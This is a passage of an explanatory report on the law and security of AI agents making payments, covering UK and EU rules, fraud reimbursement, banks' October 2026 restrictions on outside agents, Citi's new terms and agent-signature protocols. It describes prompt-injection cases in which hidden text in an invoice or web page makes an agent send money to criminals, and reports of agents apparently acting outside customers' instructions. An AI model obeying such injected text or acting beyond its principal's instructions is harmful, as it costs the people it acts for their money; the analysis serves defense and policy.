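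That last rule would fill a gap in case B by giving the bank a regulated company to pursue. But today's services carry out a payment the customer has already chosen, while a shopping agent chooses the payee and the price. In its notes, Clifford Chance describes the category as potentially adaptable to AI agents. That seems right, but someone would have to rewrite the rule on amounts and payees or define what the customer has "chosen" when she has only set a budget.

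This would be easier under a proposal in HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), which would give payment-initiation services a right to lodge a mandate with the customer's bank for a series of payments. The proposal is aimed at variable recurring payments, which let customers control the amount and timing of repeated payments from their accounts. If an agent provider used this route, the bank itself could enforce the £100 budget and reject the purchase that took the total to £115.

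### Strong customer authentication

Banks in Britain and the EU must normally apply strong customer authentication when a customer makes an electronic payment. This means checking at least two of three factors: something the customer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. The factors must be independent, so that a thief who gets one doesn't automatically get another.

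For an online payment, the check must also link to a specific amount and payee. If a customer approves £480 to Laptop World in her banking app, the approval code works only for that payment. If a criminal changes the amount to £1,900 or redirects the money to another account, the code becomes invalid. This protects her well against tampering, but someone must know the amount and payee when she approves.

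An AI agent often has neither at that point. On Monday the customer asks for a laptop under £500. On Thursday, while she is asleep, the agent finds one for £480. Her fingerprint on Monday couldn't have been tied to Laptop World and £480, and on Thursday she isn't there to give another. Pinsent Masons points out that an agent can't supply her fingerprint and that the existing exemptions offer only limited alternatives. These are the main exemptions for online payments, with the EU's limits:

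| Exemption | When the bank can skip the check | How far it helps an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Small payments | Up to €30 each, until the payments since the last check exceed €100 in total or five in number, depending on which count the bank uses | It covers a few groceries before the customer has to return |
| Trusted payees | The customer has put the payee on a list at her bank | It works for her usual shop but not for one the agent discovers |
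| Repeated payments | The same amount goes to the same payee | It suits a subscription but not shopping |
| Low fraud risk | Up to €500, if the provider's fraud rate is low enough and the payment doesn't look unusual | A €480 laptop could qualify, unless the agent's device or location looks suspicious |
| Secure corporate payments | A business uses a dedicated payment process that the regulator accepts as secure | It may suit a company's agent but not a consumer's |

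The low-risk exemption looks the most useful for shopping, but whether a bank or payment processor can use it depends on its fraud rate. To use the full €500 limit for cards, a provider must keep fraud to about €1 in every €10,000 spent. If agents' purchases are harder to distinguish from fraud, or more often fraudulent, a provider could lose the exemption for its human customers too.

Another possibility is to treat the shop as starting the payment, as with the gym. Strong customer authentication applies to payments the payer starts, so the bank would then need to check the customer only when she first agrees to the arrangement. But this requires an existing agreement between her and the shop, so it would suit an agent that reorders printer ink from one supplier, but not one that buys a laptop from whichever shop is cheapest.

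ChatGPT Wallet avoids the difficulty by having the customer approve each purchase after the agent has found the shop and the price. Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators might instead recognize a token, limited in time and scope, which the customer would create and her agent would present for later purchases. The token would solve the authentication problem but leave the question of consent open.

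Agents can also pass some checks that were meant for people. An agent that controls a customer's computer and can read her text messages may be able to enter her password and a one-time code. The bank then records a successful authentication for a payment the customer knew nothing about. Lawyers at Freshfields (2026) write that payment providers must work out how to verify that an agent is legitimate and whether they can ensure that its payments match the payer's instructions. Strong customer authentication wasn't designed to ensure that payments match instructions.

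### Is it grossly negligent to give an agent a password?

The question matters only if the payment was unauthorized, for example because criminals stole the customer's password from the agent provider and emptied her account. The bank might then refuse a refund, arguing that she shouldn't have given the provider her password.

Gross negligence is much worse than ordinary carelessness. The directive's preamble describes it as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a security code beside the card where others can easily find it. The bank must prove gross negligence, and the customer's failure must have caused the loss.

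The law also provides for customers to share some access. A customer is entitled to use a regulated payment-initiation service, so her bank can't treat that alone as negligent. An unregulated agent provider lacks this status, and the bank's terms may forbid sharing her password with it, but breaking a term isn't automatically gross negligence. A customer who signs up for a well-known company's agent in the normal way should have a good case, but one who pastes her password into an unknown app just after her bank has warned her about it probably doesn't.

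Two further rules narrow the bank's defense. If the bank failed to apply strong customer authentication where the law required it, the customer is liable only if she acted fraudulently. And in Britain, a customer who didn't act fraudulently owes nothing if someone used her card without authorization for an ordinary online purchase, however careless she was. Gross negligence therefore matters most for bank transfers.

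### Britain's reimbursement scheme

A customer who is tricked into sending money herself has authorized the payment, so the refund rules for unauthorized payments don't help her. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), a couple lost £700,000 in this way, and the Supreme Court held that a bank generally has no duty to hold back a payment its customer has clearly ordered. The court treated orders given by a human agent differently, because a bank that has reason to suspect the agent of defrauding the customer can't assume that the agent has authority.

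In October 2024 Britain began requiring banks to reimburse victims of authorized push payment fraud. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses that send money by bank transfer to another account in Britain. When it started, victims could claim up to £85,000. The sending bank normally pays within five business days, but can take longer to investigate. It recovers half of the reimbursement from the receiving bank.

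The bank may deduct up to £100 from each claim. It can refuse to pay if the customer took part in the fraud, or was grossly negligent in ignoring a specific warning, delaying reporting the fraud or withholding information about it. Neither the deduction nor the exception for gross negligence applies to customers whose vulnerability made them easier to deceive. The scheme also excludes disputes with genuine sellers, such as a shop that delivers a poor-quality laptop.

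Suppose the agent in case C sends £480 to the fake shop by bank transfer. If the customer had made the transfer herself because the website had deceived her, she would probably qualify for a refund of at least £380. But the scheme covers a fraudster who manages to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only her software. RUSI notes that the rules don't specify how the definition applies in that situation.

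RUSI gives the example of a very small business that lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster e-mails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent obeys. The bank can argue that the payment was authorized, because the owner gave the agent power to pay invoices. If the owner then applies to the reimbursement scheme, the bank can argue that nobody deceived her. RUSI concludes that such a payment may not fit comfortably under either the rules on unauthorized payments or the reimbursement scheme.

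The owner has good replies to both arguments. On authorization, RUSI itself distinguishes between permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details and permission to choose recipients. If she gave only the first, a transfer to the attacker's account was outside her consent, and the bank should refund it as unauthorized. As for the scheme, it includes charities, which can be deceived only through someone who acts for them, so it must already cover victims who are deceived through a representative. The bank could say that the representative has to be human, but a fraudster who deceives the software to take its owner's money has done much the same thing to her.

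Banks often warn customers before an unusual transfer, and a customer who ignores a specific warning may lose her claim to a refund. If her AI agent closes the warning and continues, she never had a chance to heed it, so it would be odd to call her grossly negligent unless she had told the agent to dismiss warnings. A bank that suspects fraud can do better by contacting her directly. According to the Treasury's consultation, British payment firms may now delay some payments for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect this kind of fraud and need more time to reach the customer.

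The scheme covers only bank transfers, so none of this applies if the agent pays by card. The customer would instead rely on a chargeback or, for most credit card purchases costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, on the Consumer Credit Act, which can make the card company liable alongside the shop. As in the United States, she would only need to show that the laptop never arrived. A customer who lets an agent choose among unfamiliar shops is therefore safer if the agent pays by credit card.

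### British reform

The British government intends to move the detailed rules on authentication out of legislation. In its consultation of 14 July 2026, the Treasury said it was committed to revoking the current requirements so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, can write rules that focus more on outcomes. The Treasury accepts that strong customer authentication has reduced fraud but says the requirements have also added burdensome friction.

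The consultation acknowledges that the regulations predate AI and may not fully accommodate AI agents. It asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments need updating, but doesn't propose an answer. It closed on 6 October, according to Linklaters' *UK to future proof payment services* (2026). The *Payments Forward Plan* (2026) puts the government's response in the last quarter of 2026 and new legislation in 2027 or 2028. The plan also scheduled an FCA engagement paper on payments law for between April and December 2026, before formal consultation on new rules. That work includes considering whether AI agents' payments need new regulation.

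The FCA prepared its Mills Review of AI in consumer finance with a separate engagement paper, open from 26 January to 24 February, and published the resulting report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), on 6 July. One of its seven recommendations is to "enable the foundations for agentic finance". Addleshaw Goddard explains that these foundations include a verifiable identity for the agent as well as the customer, and a way for customers to grant limited, revocable authority. The review found that one in five British adults was already open to letting AI make decisions for them. Its recommendations went to the FCA's board and did not change any refund rules.

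In October the FCA said it would develop a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and the execution of transactions (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). On 24 November it published guidance, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is summarized in Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Under the guidance, firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on if they did.

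In the same guidance, the FCA warns agent providers that calling themselves technology companies doesn't exempt them from regulation. A provider whose agent carries out payment services may need the FCA's permission. This could matter more to customers than the guidance for banks, because a provider that became a regulated payment-initiation service would also take on that regime's duties to compensate banks. The FCA plans a policy sprint with firms and technology providers, but its guidance doesn't specify who pays in case B.

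### The EU's new regulation

The EU is replacing its directive with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state, and a third directive, which mainly covers licensing and supervising payment firms. Negotiators reached political agreement in late 2025, and the Council of the EU published the final compromise texts on 23 April 2026, according to Matheson's *PSD3 and PSR published* (2026). In its July consultation, the British Treasury still called the reform a provisional agreement.

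The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. In April, Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) estimated that it would apply from the first half of 2028. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* says the rules on checking that a payee's name matches the account will apply six months after the rest. Until the regulation applies, the existing rules on consent, authentication and refunds remain in force.

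The European Commission proposed the regulation in 2023, before shopping agents were in common use, and its main changes concern fraud and competition. They don't include a specific rule on when an AI agent's payment counts as the customer's, but some could still affect agents. Payment providers will have to monitor transactions more closely, and may have to give refunds if they don't. Companies that supply the technology for strong customer authentication can become liable for up to the value of the payment if they fail to support it. That could include an agent provider whose wallet performs the checks.

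The regulation also requires banks to refund consumers when a fraudster deceives them by posing as their bank. That rule doesn't cover Case C, where the fraudster posed as a shop. An EU customer whose agent sends €480 to a fake shop by bank transfer would have to show that the payment fell outside her consent or that her bank failed in its fraud checks.

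## How banks detect and restrict customers' AI agents

A bank has to decide whether to let an open session continue, usually within seconds and without knowing what the customer told her AI agent. Banks designed their fraud systems to distinguish a customer from a criminal who has her password, and an AI agent resembles both. In October 2026, several of the largest American banks responded by limiting outside agents to read-only access to customers' accounts.

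### What fraud systems look for

A fraud system collects data while someone logs in, compares it with the customer's past sessions and with known attacks, and combines the results into a risk score. The session continues if the score is low, but if it is higher, the bank may ask for more proof, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, or block the session. No single signal is enough to identify fraud, because honest customers also buy new computers, travel abroad and type differently when injured.

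An AI agent that works in the customer's own browser weakens each of the usual signals:

| Signal | What the bank compares | What changes when the agent uses her browser |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Browser version, screen size, and a stored file that marks a computer the bank has seen before | Nothing, because it is the same browser on the same computer |
| Network address | Where the connection comes from, and whether the address belongs to a home or a data centre | Nothing, if the browser connects from her home as usual |
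| Typing | How long each key stays down and the gaps between keys | The agent may fill in a whole field at once, but so does a password manager |
| Pointer movement | The path and speed of the pointer between clicks | The pointer may jump straight to a button, but some people navigate by keyboard or with accessibility software |
| Speed | How long the user spends on each page | The AI model takes time to choose each step, so the session may be no faster than hers |
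| Login history | Her usual days, hours and actions | She may have logged in herself before handing over to the agent |

Typing and pointer movement are the most promising signals in this case, because they depend on who or what is operating the browser. But a developer can program an agent to pause at random and move the pointer in a curve, and so can a criminal. The bank also has to keep monitoring after login, because a customer may sign in with her fingerprint and then ask her agent to pay the bills, which a check at the login page would miss.

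Bank executives describe the results as poor. One told Axios (Mills 2026, *Scoop*) that the bank struggles to tell agents apart and to determine whether a customer authorized an agent or it got into her account some other way. Other sources said that many banks can't tell whether the customer directed an agent's activity. These accounts fit what Ward said about Truist and what Faulkner reported about his clients, but they are all impressions, not measured detection rates.

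A proper test of a detector would have people and several AI agents do the same tasks on the same banking site, from the same computers. It would then count the agents the detector caught and the people it flagged by mistake. A company that advertises only how many agents its product catches leaves out the mistaken flags, which determine how much trouble the product will cause.

### Catching automation without catching fraud

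A detector can flag most automated logins and few human ones and still be nearly useless against criminals. In an invented example, a bank has 1,000,000 logins in a day, including 20,000 from customers' AI agents and 200 from criminals' software. Its detector flags 95% of automated logins and 1% of human ones.

| Who or what logs in | Logins | Share flagged | Logins flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers themselves | 979,800 | 1% | 9,798 |
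| Customers' AI agents | 20,000 | 95% | 19,000 |
| Criminals' software | 200 | 95% | 190 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 28,988 |

Of the roughly 29,000 flagged logins, 190 (0.7%) are criminal. If the bank blocked every flagged login, it would block about 150 legitimate logins for each criminal one, and 10 criminal logins would still get through.

Improving the detector would barely help. A detector that caught every automated login and never flagged a human would still flag 20,200 logins, of which 200 (about 1%) would be criminal. It can't do better because it only distinguishes software from humans, and most of the software belongs to customers.

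The same detector would have done better before customers had agents. If people had made those 20,000 logins themselves, it would have flagged about 10,200 logins, 1.9% of them criminal. If agents made 100,000 of the million logins, that share would fall below 0.2%, with no change in the detector or the number of criminals.

The bank could then check what each flagged session does with the money, such as whether it adds a new payee, changes the phone number that receives security codes, or tries to empty the account. Suppose this second check picks out 80% of the flagged criminal logins and 2% of the flagged honest ones. That leaves 152 criminal logins and 576 honest ones, so about one in five is criminal. The bank can phone these 728 customers in a day much more easily than the 29,000 flagged by the first check.

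But some genuine agents will fail the second check. An agent that moves a customer's savings to a bank with a better interest rate adds a new payee and empties the account, just as a thief would. The check may also miss case C, in which a fake shop deceives a genuine agent, because a $480 payment to a shop looks like ordinary spending. In the table, that session is one of the 20,000 from customers' agents.

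### The restrictions of October 2026

Within about a week in mid-October, several big banks decided not to rely on telling authorized agents from fraudulent ones. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) identified four of the largest American banks that blocked agents using a customer's login. All four allowed outside agents to see accounts but not to move money on their own.

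The banks gave somewhat different reasons, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times report and the banks' statements. Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it developed procedures to establish who is liable for payments an AI authorizes. The bank wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and is working with agent providers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved.

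JPMorgan Chase announced on its third-quarter results call that it would block AI agents from client accounts, citing a risk of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. It won't let outside agents operate in its systems until it has finished building its own tools to protect customers. Citi said it doesn't allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms. Morgan Stanley had also begun blocking outside agents by 22 October, according to people who spoke to Mills.

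Those people also said that in most cases banks had found, an agent had entered a customer's account with the customer's permission and login details. Banks call this unauthorized because most of them require customers to log in themselves. Here, "unauthorized" means that the bank hasn't given permission, so reports of "unauthorized agents" in bank accounts may mostly describe customers using software they chose.

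Some banks had noticed agents contacting call centers or appearing to act independently of the customer's instructions. The second observation is uncertain because a bank can't see those instructions. An agent that cancels a transfer at 3 a.m. may have malfunctioned, or its owner may have asked it to cancel if her paycheck hadn't arrived.

A Morgan Stanley spokesperson denied that the bank had observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This doesn't necessarily contradict the other accounts, because the bank could have found customers' own agents on its platforms, or blocked agents as a precaution, without seeing any go rogue. The accounts of misbehaving agents come from unnamed sources and omit how many agents there were and whether any customer lost money.

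Mills reports that most banks allow agents read-only access to accounts or are moving toward it, as they already do for budgeting programs such as Quicken. Citi's customers can grant this access through certain open banking providers, companies that connect outside software to accounts. An agent with this access could warn a customer that her electricity bill is due and that her balance is too low to cover it, but she would have to move the money herself.

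The login restrictions don't stop an agent from shopping with a card. A customer who can't let her agent into her checking account may still be able to give it her debit card number, although JPMorgan has separately blocked agents from using its credit cards this way.

### New terms for customers

Blocking fails when the bank doesn't recognize an agent, so banks have also changed their contracts to cover the agents that get in. Citi (2026) added a section on outside AI agents to its online user agreement in November. It cautions customers against using one, and then sets out what happens to a customer who ignores the caution:

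- If she gives an agent her login details or lets it into her account, Citi will treat everything it does as authorized by her.
- If those details are then "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", Citi will treat whatever anyone does with them as authorized by her too.
- She is responsible if the agent misunderstands her, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law".
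- She, and not Citi, must monitor the agent.
- Citi has no obligation to investigate whether the agent's actions were authorized or valid, even if they conflict with her instructions.

The section defines agents broadly, to include software that takes "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or non-autonomous action" on a customer's behalf, whether or not it uses an AI model. This seems to cover a password manager that fills in a customer's login. The section exempts any agent or tool that Citi provides.

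JPMorgan, PNC, Citizens and Wells Fargo have made similar changes to their terms, with Wells Fargo's taking effect on 24 November, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, an article on the Korean news site Wikitree.

Ordinary password rules already covered much of this. An earlier version of Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions* makes a customer who shares her password responsible for the other party's transfers "even if that third-party exceeds your authorization". First Citizens (2026), a different bank, has nearly the same rule in an agreement that took effect on 17 November. It applies to a customer who gives her login details to "any person", which would probably include the company that runs an AI agent.

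Citi's section goes further than these rules mainly in how it treats leaks and investigations, and federal law is least likely to allow those parts.

### Which of these terms federal law permits

A bank can't use a contract to take away a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so each term is enforceable only where the result would be the same under the act alone.

| What happens to the money | Citi's terms | A consumer's position under Regulation E |
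|---|---|---|
| An agent with her password spends $1,900 instead of $500 | She bears the loss | Probably the same, because she furnished the access |
| A hacker steals her password from the agent provider and takes $1,900 | She bears the loss | The bank bears all but $50 if she reports promptly |
| Hidden text on a web page makes her agent send $480 to a criminal | She bears the loss, unless the law provides otherwise | Unsettled |
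| Her agent makes a payment after she tells the bank that its access has ended | Not specifically addressed | The bank bears most or all of the loss |

The term on leaked passwords conflicts most clearly with the law, because it treats the hacker's transfer as authorized, while the CFPB treats it as unauthorized. A court should therefore refuse to apply the term to a consumer in this situation.

The question is harder to decide if the provider deliberately passes her password to another company, for example one that runs part of the provider's service. Citi could argue that she furnished access to the provider, which then shared it on her behalf. She could answer that she chose only the provider and had never heard of the other company.

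The term on investigations has a lawful use, because a bank that receives a valid login and payment instruction can usually carry out the instruction without checking what the customer told her software. But the term can't relieve the bank of its duty under Regulation E to investigate if she later reports the transfer as an error.

Citi's agreement also makes the bank's records of what was done with a customer's login conclusive unless there is "substantial evidence to the contrary". This clause can't shift the burden of proof from the bank to a consumer in a lawsuit over an unauthorized transfer.

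Citi also cannot make a consumer pay more because she failed to watch her agent. Her share of the loss can increase only if she misses the reporting deadlines, but an invalid term can still lead her to miss them. A customer who reads that every use of a leaked password counts as her own may not report the loss. More than 60 days after her statement, she could start to lose money that the bank would otherwise have had to refund.

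The agreement also applies to sole proprietors and other small businesses, which the act doesn't protect. Suppose a bakery gives its agent provider the login to its business account, and a hacker steals that login. The bakery has accepted responsibility for unauthorized access by third parties using its login. It has also agreed that Citi's security procedures are commercially reasonable, which matters under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. A judge would decide that question independently, so the bakery could still argue that the procedures were too weak for its account. But it would be in a much worse position than a consumer whose password was stolen.

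### What American regulators have done

Regulators seem to prefer the restrictions to the new terms. According to Albu, officials privately welcomed the banks' decision to limit agents and thought the law might need to be clearer about how customers authorize autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. Bank executives had contacted the Federal Reserve about the rapid growth in customers using agents for financial transactions. The Fed declined to comment.

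Private approval doesn't give banks or customers a rule to follow. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their guidance throughout the year. In September, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach. But bank supervisors have been paying more attention to AI in general. Six people familiar with the matter told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), for *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain its risks.

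The scrutiny of account terms that PYMNTS reported on 7 December is about whether the terms are unfair to customers. Under federal consumer law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

A bank could defend its terms by arguing that customers can avoid the harm entirely by not sharing their passwords. That argument is reasonable when an agent overspends, because the customer chose the agent and ignored a warning. It is weaker for leaks, because customers can't inspect the provider's security and the law already makes the bank bear that loss. Regulators could also challenge the term on leaks as deceptive, arguing that it misleads customers about rights they still have.

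### The case for blocking

A bank password lets an agent do far more than the customer usually intends. Someone who logs in to Citi's website can pay bills, send wires abroad, take cash advances on a credit card and apply for new accounts. Citi treats an online application as if the customer had signed it on paper. A customer who wants an agent to pay her electricity bill can't give it a password that works only for that.

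The bank would also be taking a risk it can't estimate. It doesn't know which AI model the agent uses, how well the provider protects passwords, or whether the agent will obey instructions hidden on a web page. If a court later decides that the bank must cover some of these losses, as Lande warns it might, the bank will owe refunds for transactions made by software it never tested. Bank of America wants to know who is liable before it lets agents move money, which is sensible given these risks.

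Blocking an agent is also easier to undo than a bad transfer. A bank that keeps agents out for a year and then finds they are safe has cost its customers some convenience, but it may never recover the money if it lets them in and thousands of accounts are emptied in a night. Mills reports that banks have prepared for this kind of event by making "day after" plans for restoring customers' access to their accounts.

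### The case against blocking

The money belongs to the customer, who may have good reasons to let an agent manage it. Someone who forgets to pay bills, or whose disability makes a banking website hard to use, could benefit more from an agent that acts for them than from one that only sends reminders. Banks already let customers set up automatic payments and, with the right paperwork, appoint another person to manage their accounts.

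Banks also have a large financial interest in keeping agents away from deposits. Lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle cash into products that pay more. According to figures in Albu, the average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, while an AI assistant could automatically move the cash to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. At those rates, $10,000 would earn $10 a year in the checking account and at least $330 if moved.

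JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. A report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, estimated that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. Customers can already move this money themselves, but the banks profit because most never do. An AI agent could move it for them without their having to remember.

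The economist was concerned about lending as well as the banks' profits. Banks use cheap deposits to fund loans, so if agents moved large sums at once, credit could become more expensive or harder to get. That is a serious argument for limiting how fast agents can move deposits, but it has nothing to do with fraud. A regulator is better placed to weigh it than a bank that would profit from the limits.

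Exempting banks' own tools makes the competition problem worse. Citi's new terms, for example, don't apply to agents that Citi provides. If a bank admits only its own agent, the customer is left with one whose owner loses money whenever it recommends a better account elsewhere. Giving outside agents read-only access reduces this problem, because they can still tell the customer that she is earning almost no interest and explain how to switch.

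The near-simultaneous restrictions also look bad for competition, since a customer who dislikes her bank's policy may find the same one at the next big bank. But companies don't break American antitrust law merely by making the same decision at the same time, and the banks had an obvious common reason to act. Given the deposit figures, a bank should explain what would make it lift the restrictions, though the figures don't prove that the security concerns are a pretext. Several executives told Mills that the industry needs to find a middle ground, and a bank could start by giving agents limited access that doesn't require the customer's password.

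### Whether the customer's permission is enough

Amazon's suit against Perplexity raises the same conflict, because customers had given Perplexity's shopping Assistant access to their accounts and Amazon wanted to block it. The case is back in the district court without a final judgment. The Ninth Circuit viewed the customer as the one who accessed the site, which for now makes it harder for a site to use the federal anti-hacking law against an agent provider.

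The ruling doesn't require the site to let the agent in. Amazon can still try to block the Assistant by technical means, and so can a bank. A bank can also enforce its contract with the customer, for example by suspending her online access if she keeps sharing her password.

A bank that sued an agent provider might have a better case than Amazon's if the provider stores the customer's password and logs in from its own servers, rather than working through the customer's computer as the Assistant did. The bank might also sue in a part of the country where the Ninth Circuit's decisions aren't binding.

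The bank could instead argue that its terms withdraw the customer's own permission to access its systems whenever she uses an agent. But then the customer herself would be breaking an anti-hacking law by using software to look at her own bank account. A court would probably want very clear legal authority before accepting that argument.

Technical blocking is therefore a bank's surest remedy, but it works only if the bank can recognize the agent. If a bank blocks every agent it recognizes, providers have the same reason to hide their agents that Perplexity had for leaving its Assistant unlabeled, and the bank will mostly block agents that don't try to hide.

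## How an AI agent can prove who operates it

A bank that wants to admit only some AI agents needs a way to recognize them that criminals can't copy. Agent credentials are meant to provide this. They are data that an agent presents to prove its identity, operator or permissions, and most rely on digital signatures. They help a bank or shop recognize agents whose providers want to be recognized, but they don't expose an agent that hides what it is.

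### Why a name isn't enough

A browser names itself in every request it sends to a website, in a line called the User-Agent. An AI agent can put its name there, but any other program can send the same name. Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, gives the example of "ChatGPT-User/1.0" in its guide for merchants, *Accept agent traffic without getting scraped*. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an honest agent may also need to present itself as an ordinary browser, instead of giving its own name, for pages to display properly.

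A network address is harder to fake, but it may not identify the agent's operator. Many providers rent servers from cloud companies, which own the addresses and have many other customers. Buying dedicated addresses is slow and expensive, and they may come with a bad reputation from an earlier owner. A provider could instead agree on a password with each website. That works for a few partners, but a shopping agent may visit thousands of shops, and any of them could leak its password.

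### How signed requests work

With a digital signature, the receiver can check who sent a request without holding any secret. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has published a standard called HTTP Message Signatures for signing parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth is a proposal to use that standard for automated traffic. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google wrote the current draft, which became an IETF working group document on 1 September 2026. It works as follows:

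1. The provider keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key on its website, in a file called a key directory.
2. When the agent sends a request, its software lists the parts it will sign. These must include the name of the site it is contacting, the address of the key directory, the times when the signature was created and will expire, and a number that identifies the key.
3. The software joins these parts into one text, signs the text with the private key, and attaches the signature and the list to the request.
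4. The receiver gets the public key from the directory, or uses a saved copy, and rebuilds the text from the request. It accepts the signature only if it matches the text and hasn't expired.

The receiver never has the agent's private key, so a thief who breaks into a shop's systems can't use what he finds there to sign requests as the agent.

Under this scheme, an agent's identity is the web address where its provider publishes the keys. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature proves only that someone with one of those keys signed the listed parts of the request. It doesn't prove "who operates the Agent, whether the Agent is benign", or whether anyone authorized the request. If the address belongs to a well-known company, a bank can link it to that company on its own. But a criminal can register a new address, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. The draft's main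 benefit is that a bank can tell that today's agent comes from the same address as the one that behaved well last month.

The receiver also has to check that the key belongs to the address named in the request. Suppose a shop has saved a criminal's key from an earlier visit, and he now signs a request with that key but gives a famous provider's address. If the shop looks up keys only by number, it will find his key, accept the signature and attribute the request to the provider. The provider can't detect or stop this, because the shop never consults the provider's directory.

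Someone could also copy a signed request, for example from a badly protected log file. If the signature covers only the site's name, the thief can attach it to any other request to that site until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. At a bank, a criminal's request to change a customer's phone number could then appear to come from a known agent, though the criminal would still need access to the customer's account.

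A one-time value, called a nonce, prevents this kind of reuse. The agent includes a new random nonce in each signature, and the receiver rejects any nonce it has already seen. Meunier and Major recommended a random 64-byte nonce in the August version of their draft. The September version adds no requirement of its own and refers readers to the underlying standard.

Patton (2025), who works at Cloudflare, told the IETF group responsible for web requests that signatures of this kind might not be secure enough for Web Bot Auth. He and a colleague proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy would be useless on any other connection. This is difficult for the many websites that receive their traffic through an intermediary such as Cloudflare, which ends the agent's connection and opens another to the site. Meunier and Major put the signature in the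 request itself so that it still reaches the site.

### What Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds

Web Bot Auth leaves each website to decide which addresses to trust. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, adds a registry of agents that Visa has approved. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that merchants, or companies that handle their web traffic, check agents' signatures against the registry. The protocol also lets agents send signed data about the customer and the payment.

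In case A, the agent orders a laptop for $480. The beginning of its request to the shop might look like this, with the long values shortened and the signature details spread over several lines:

```
POST /checkout HTTP/1.1
Host: laptopworld.example
Signature-Input: sig2=("@authority" "@path");
    created=1780000000;
    expires=1780000480;
    keyid="shopping-agent-7";
    alg="ed25519";
    nonce="e8N7S2MF...";
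    tag="agent-payer-auth"
Signature: sig2=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

| Field | What it means | What the shop checks |
|---|---|---|
| `@authority` and `@path` | The signature covers the shop's name and the page, here the checkout | The request reached the shop and page that the agent signed for |
| `created` and `expires` | The start and end of the signature's life, in seconds since the beginning of 1970 | The current time falls between them, and they are at most 480 seconds (eight minutes) apart |
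| `keyid` | The number or name of the agent's key | Visa's registry lists this key |
| `alg` | The signing method | The shop's software supports it |
| `nonce` | The one-time value | No earlier request used it |
| `tag` | Whether the agent is browsing or paying | A checkout request has the tag for paying |
| `Signature` | The signature itself | It matches the rebuilt text and the public key |

Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Cloudflare can run these checks for a merchant before the request reaches the shop. The tag stops an agent from using a signature made for browsing to place an order. Signatures expire within eight minutes, which keeps the shop's work manageable because it has to remember each one-time value only until then.

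The agent can send two more sets of data with the request. One identifies the customer. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants that covers both networks, lists its fields:

- an ID token, which is a statement signed by Visa that identifies the customer
- optional details about her device and location
- the same one-time value as in the main request
- the key number, the signing method and a separate signature

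The repeated one-time value lets the shop confirm that the customer's data belongs to this request. Without it, a thief could copy her data from one request and attach it to another.

The other set of data concerns the payment. In Cloudflare's example, it includes a payment token, its expiry date, a code for this transaction, and a number that identifies the company that requested the token. The main signature in the example doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the price. If someone changed the price from $480 to $1,900, the signature would still pass, but the payment should fail because Visa issues the token for one merchant and one amount. An agent can also protect the body by signing a digest of the body, a short value that changes if anyone alters the contents.

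A shop can reject a legitimate agent's signature because of a software bug or a difference in how the two sides implement the specification. Cloudflare's *Tell a real agent from a scraper* notes that Visa's specification doesn't set the length of a random value used in one of the two signing methods. Visa's sample code uses a different length from a related standard, so Cloudflare's software tries both. The two sides must also build exactly the same text, because a single different character makes the signature fail.

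The request signature can't by itself establish that the agent is legitimate or that the customer gave permission, though *Trusted Agent Protocol*, Visa's developer page on GitHub, claims that it lets merchants confirm both. Whether the agent is legitimate depends on how well Visa vetted its provider, and confirming the customer's permission requires separate proof of what she asked for. A shop can confirm that a registered agent sent an order, but the order may still be mistaken, as in case B.

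### "Know your agent" checks

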